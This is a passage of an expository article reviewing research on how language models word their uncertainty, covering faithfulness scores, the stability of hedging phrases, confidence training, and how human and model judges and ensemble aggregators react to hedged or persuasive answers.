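Suppose a response makes two claims, and the model's other samples support each 90% of the time. If the response states one claim flatly (1.0) and introduces the other with "possibly" (0.5), the gaps are 0.1 and 0.4. They average 0.25, so the response scores 0.75.

The researchers score a whole question set by giving equal weight to every level of internal confidence. A model that states everything with full certainty scores 0.5, because its wording matches its confidence when that confidence is high and overstates it when it is low. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 and often wrote with nearly full certainty even when their samples disagreed. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best prompt for each question set.

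In MetaFaith, one model writes a standing instruction for another. The most effective version tells the second model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Between half and three quarters of the gain remained when the instruction contained only the hedging examples. Human raters preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from a simple request 83% of the time.

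These scores don't show that the models hedged in the right places. A model that sounds 50% sure of everything would score 0.75, because its wording would differ from its internal confidence by 0.25 on average. None of the four models in the PopQA test scored higher, so some of the improvement could come just from hedging more.

A prompt designed to make a model's confidence match its accuracy can also reduce faithfulness. Fact-and-Reflection has a model list relevant facts and reflect on them before answering. In tests of four models, it cut faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

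### Do hedging phrases keep their meaning?

A model might use hedging phrases consistently but in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever 90% of its samples agreed, an ensemble's designer could learn to read "perhaps" as 90%. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 question sets. They measured each model's internal confidence by the agreement among its samples, then averaged it over the sentences containing each phrase. They then checked how well these averages predicted internal confidence on new questions.

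The table shows five of the models. The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' averages within a question set, divided by their mean. The rank correlations show how similar the order of the phrases is across question sets, calculated with and without unhedged statements.

| Model | Error, same question set | Error, other question sets | Spread | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedges only |
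|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The phrases' meanings were fairly stable within a question set but less stable across sets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prediction was off by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and by 22 on other sets. Most models appeared to rank the phrases in a similar order across sets, but for several models this was largely due to the difference between hedging and not hedging. When only the hedges were compared, Qwen3-32B's rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

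Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of the 13 models, probably in part because all its phrases went with similar levels of internal confidence. Such phrases are easy to predict but tell a reader little. Adding a MetaFaith-style instruction reduced the spread of these levels in all four models tested with it, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama. This adds to the suspicion that such instructions produce more hedging without making the hedges more informative.

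The choice of phrase did carry some information about correctness, since wrong answers tended to contain phrases that went with lower internal confidence. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicts between sources of knowledge, groups answers from a Qwen model and a Llama model by their wording and reports a much stronger relationship.

| Wording | Qwen answers | Right | Llama answers | Right |
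|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Both models were far more accurate when they wrote "certainly" than when they wrote "possibly". The main weakness is that Qwen used none of these phrases in two thirds of its answers. Those answers were right 59% of the time, close to the 62% for all its answers, so readers could learn almost nothing about an answer's accuracy from the lack of a phrase. The result comes from one system and one question set, and Liu and Cohan's findings suggest that the same phrases could mean something different elsewhere.

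Readers also have to interpret hedges the way the model uses them. Terranova and colleagues asked 23 open models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They converted each hedged answer into a probability by matching it to the most similar phrases that native speakers had rated. On average, these probabilities were better calibrated than the percentages the models stated, but worse than token probabilities or agreement among ten samples. Calibration was best in English, although the difference from French was not statistically significant.

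On free-text answers the ranking changed, but neither signal was usable as a probability without recalibration. In a check on a few models, hedges had an ECE of 0.490 and token probabilities 0.537, which are average errors of about 50 percentage points. Asking for hedges may also worsen the calibration of token probabilities, the better signal on multiple-choice questions. Their ECE on those questions was 0.11 with the basic prompt and 0.28 when the prompt asked for a hedged answer and gave five examples.

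### Training models to word their confidence faithfully

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small models to give a confidence score with each sentence. The main reward was for scores that matched agreement among the model's samples. The model also had to predict what share of its scores would match. If *F_pred* is the predicted share and *F_gold* the actual one, the quality of the prediction is

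$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When a response was more faithful than average, the researchers multiplied the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + *Z*. If a model predicts that 90% of its scores will match and only 50% do, *Z* is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84; a perfect prediction would make it 2. Training therefore rewards faithful responses most when the model also predicted their faithfulness accurately.

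A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then turned the confidence scores into hedging phrases. Human raters judged the results more varied, natural, helpful and suitable than those of an earlier training method in at least 95% of comparisons on each criterion. Because the second model wrote the hedges, the quality of their wording was no evidence of how well the trained model's confidence scores matched its accuracy.

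The table gives averages over ten question sets. Faithfulness is a revised version of the MetaFaith score. For the trained models, it applies to the numerical scores before editing. The Brier score evaluates the model's internal confidence, measured by agreement among samples. The two commercial models received MetaFaith instructions.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of internal confidence |
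|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

Uniform hedging probably doesn't explain the trained models' scores, because the improvement held at low, medium and high internal confidence. It also remained after the second model edited the answers, with faithfulness of 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen.

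Training taught Llama to report its internal confidence well, and it was the most faithful model in the table, but it was right far less often than GPT-5. Its internal confidence was also a poor guide to its errors. It got a Brier score of 0.26, where lower is better, and would have scored at most 0.24 by giving its average accuracy on each question set as its confidence in every answer.

As in the Sydney example, this kind of faithfulness also requires a model to express certainty about any error that all its samples repeat.

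### How people read a model's explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. They saw each question and the model's explanation, but not its token probabilities. Most lacked the expertise to check the answers to the exam questions. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on those questions when they read the ordinary explanations.

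The participants were also much worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Model and questions | AUROC of token probabilities | AUROC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of their actual confidence. Participants trusted the answers more with each step up in stated certainty.

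Long explanations also raised participants' confidence more than short ones did, and short ones raised it more than bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is A". But the extra text didn't help participants spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's token probabilities. They kept only the cases in which "not sure" accompanied a low probability, "somewhat sure" a medium one and "sure" a high one. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Nobody used a system with matched wording, because the researchers selected these cases from existing data. They also fitted the probability cut-offs to the same data.

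The matched wording improved participants' estimates, but it didn't make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Wording that reflects the model's doubt can help a reader notice a doubtful answer, but the reader still needs another way to find the right one.

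### How models read hedged and persuasive answers

In an ensemble, the reader is often another model. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judge models. The researchers added confident or hesitant phrases to answers without changing their content. Each judge received a reference answer and marked the response right or wrong. The table shows how often the judges marked 844 correct answers from GPT-4 as right.

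| Judge | Plain wording | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the hedged answers, even though it could check them against the reference answer. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", are close to a refusal, which may explain some of the rejections. The wording barely affected human judges, whose verdicts on a sample of 100 answers were accurate 87.3% of the time with plain wording and 87.0% with hedges.

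Hedging had a larger effect when a judge chose between two models' responses. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o over the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. In a separate test where exactly one of two responses was right, GPT-4o's choices as judge changed much less. It chose the right response 93.3% of the time with plain wording and 88.3% when only the right response contained a hedge.

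No one appears to have repeated the test on current models, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Larger judges were generally less sensitive to the wording, so newer ones may do better. However, GPT-4o's losses on question answering show that size alone was not enough.

Giving less weight to a hedged answer is sometimes reasonable. The researchers added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the best response was to ignore the hedges. But in *Don't Pick a Winner*, answers with "not sure" or "possibly" were right only about 30% of the time, so a judge would have had good reason to trust them less.

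Models can also be too easily persuaded by confident prose. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one copy of a small open model explain a true answer neutrally and another argue forcefully for a false one. A third copy, acting as judge, sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. The experiment didn't test a case where both copies wrote neutrally, so it can't show how many of these errors the persuasive style caused.

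### When a model writes the ensemble's answer

In Model Council, a feature of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, GPT and Claude models each research the same question. Microsoft says the system keeps both reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Its description doesn't mention voting or confidence weights. If the system uses neither, the weight a caveat gets in the summary would depend on how the summarizing model interprets it, though users can still check the original reports.

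Other systems merge the responses into a new one. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) points out that the merged answer can differ from every response that went into it. Without fixed weights for the responses, a designer can't easily tell whether a hedge changed the result.

The writing model's instructions can also work against hedged claims. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives a sample prompt that instructs the model to choose the clearest phrasing among the candidate responses. If the responses disagree and their text doesn't settle the matter, the model should omit the claim or mark it as uncertain. A flat statement is often clearer than a qualified one, so a model following these instructions might drop a useful caveat or favor the less careful response.

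A reader that marked down every expression of doubt would penalize a model for being candid. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Qwen and Llama were about equally accurate overall, at 62% and 60%, but Llama expressed doubt, with phrases such as "I believe" or "not sure", in 29% of its answers and Qwen in only 8%. The reader would therefore mark down Llama far more often.

A writing model that prefers unhedged answers could reduce an ensemble's accuracy. Suppose one model writes "I think" when answering a set of two-option questions and is right 70% of the time, while another answers the same questions without hedging and is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the first model is right in 61% of the cases where they disagree, so a writing model that always chose the unhedged answer would be right in only 39% of those cases.

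Only parts of this argument have direct experimental support. Hedges lowered the ratings that several older judge models gave to right answers, and two models of similar accuracy hedged at very different rates. We can only infer that current models react in the same way, and that a model writing a merged answer treats hedges as a judge does. Unlike a judge, a writing model can include the caveat in its answer instead of choosing a side. It also sees all the responses together, so it might reject a hedged dissent for being in the minority as well as for its weaker wording. Lone answers lost out to the majority in some debates.

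It is also unclear whether asking for caveats does more harm than good, because caveats that track correctness could help a writing model more than any bias against hedging hurts it. A designer can reduce the influence of wording by asking each model for its answer in plain prose and its confidence in a separate field. The system can then recalibrate the confidence numbers and use a fixed rule to choose an answer before the writing model sees anything. The writing model can still add a caveat to the final answer, but the wording of each model's doubts no longer affects which answer the system chooses.
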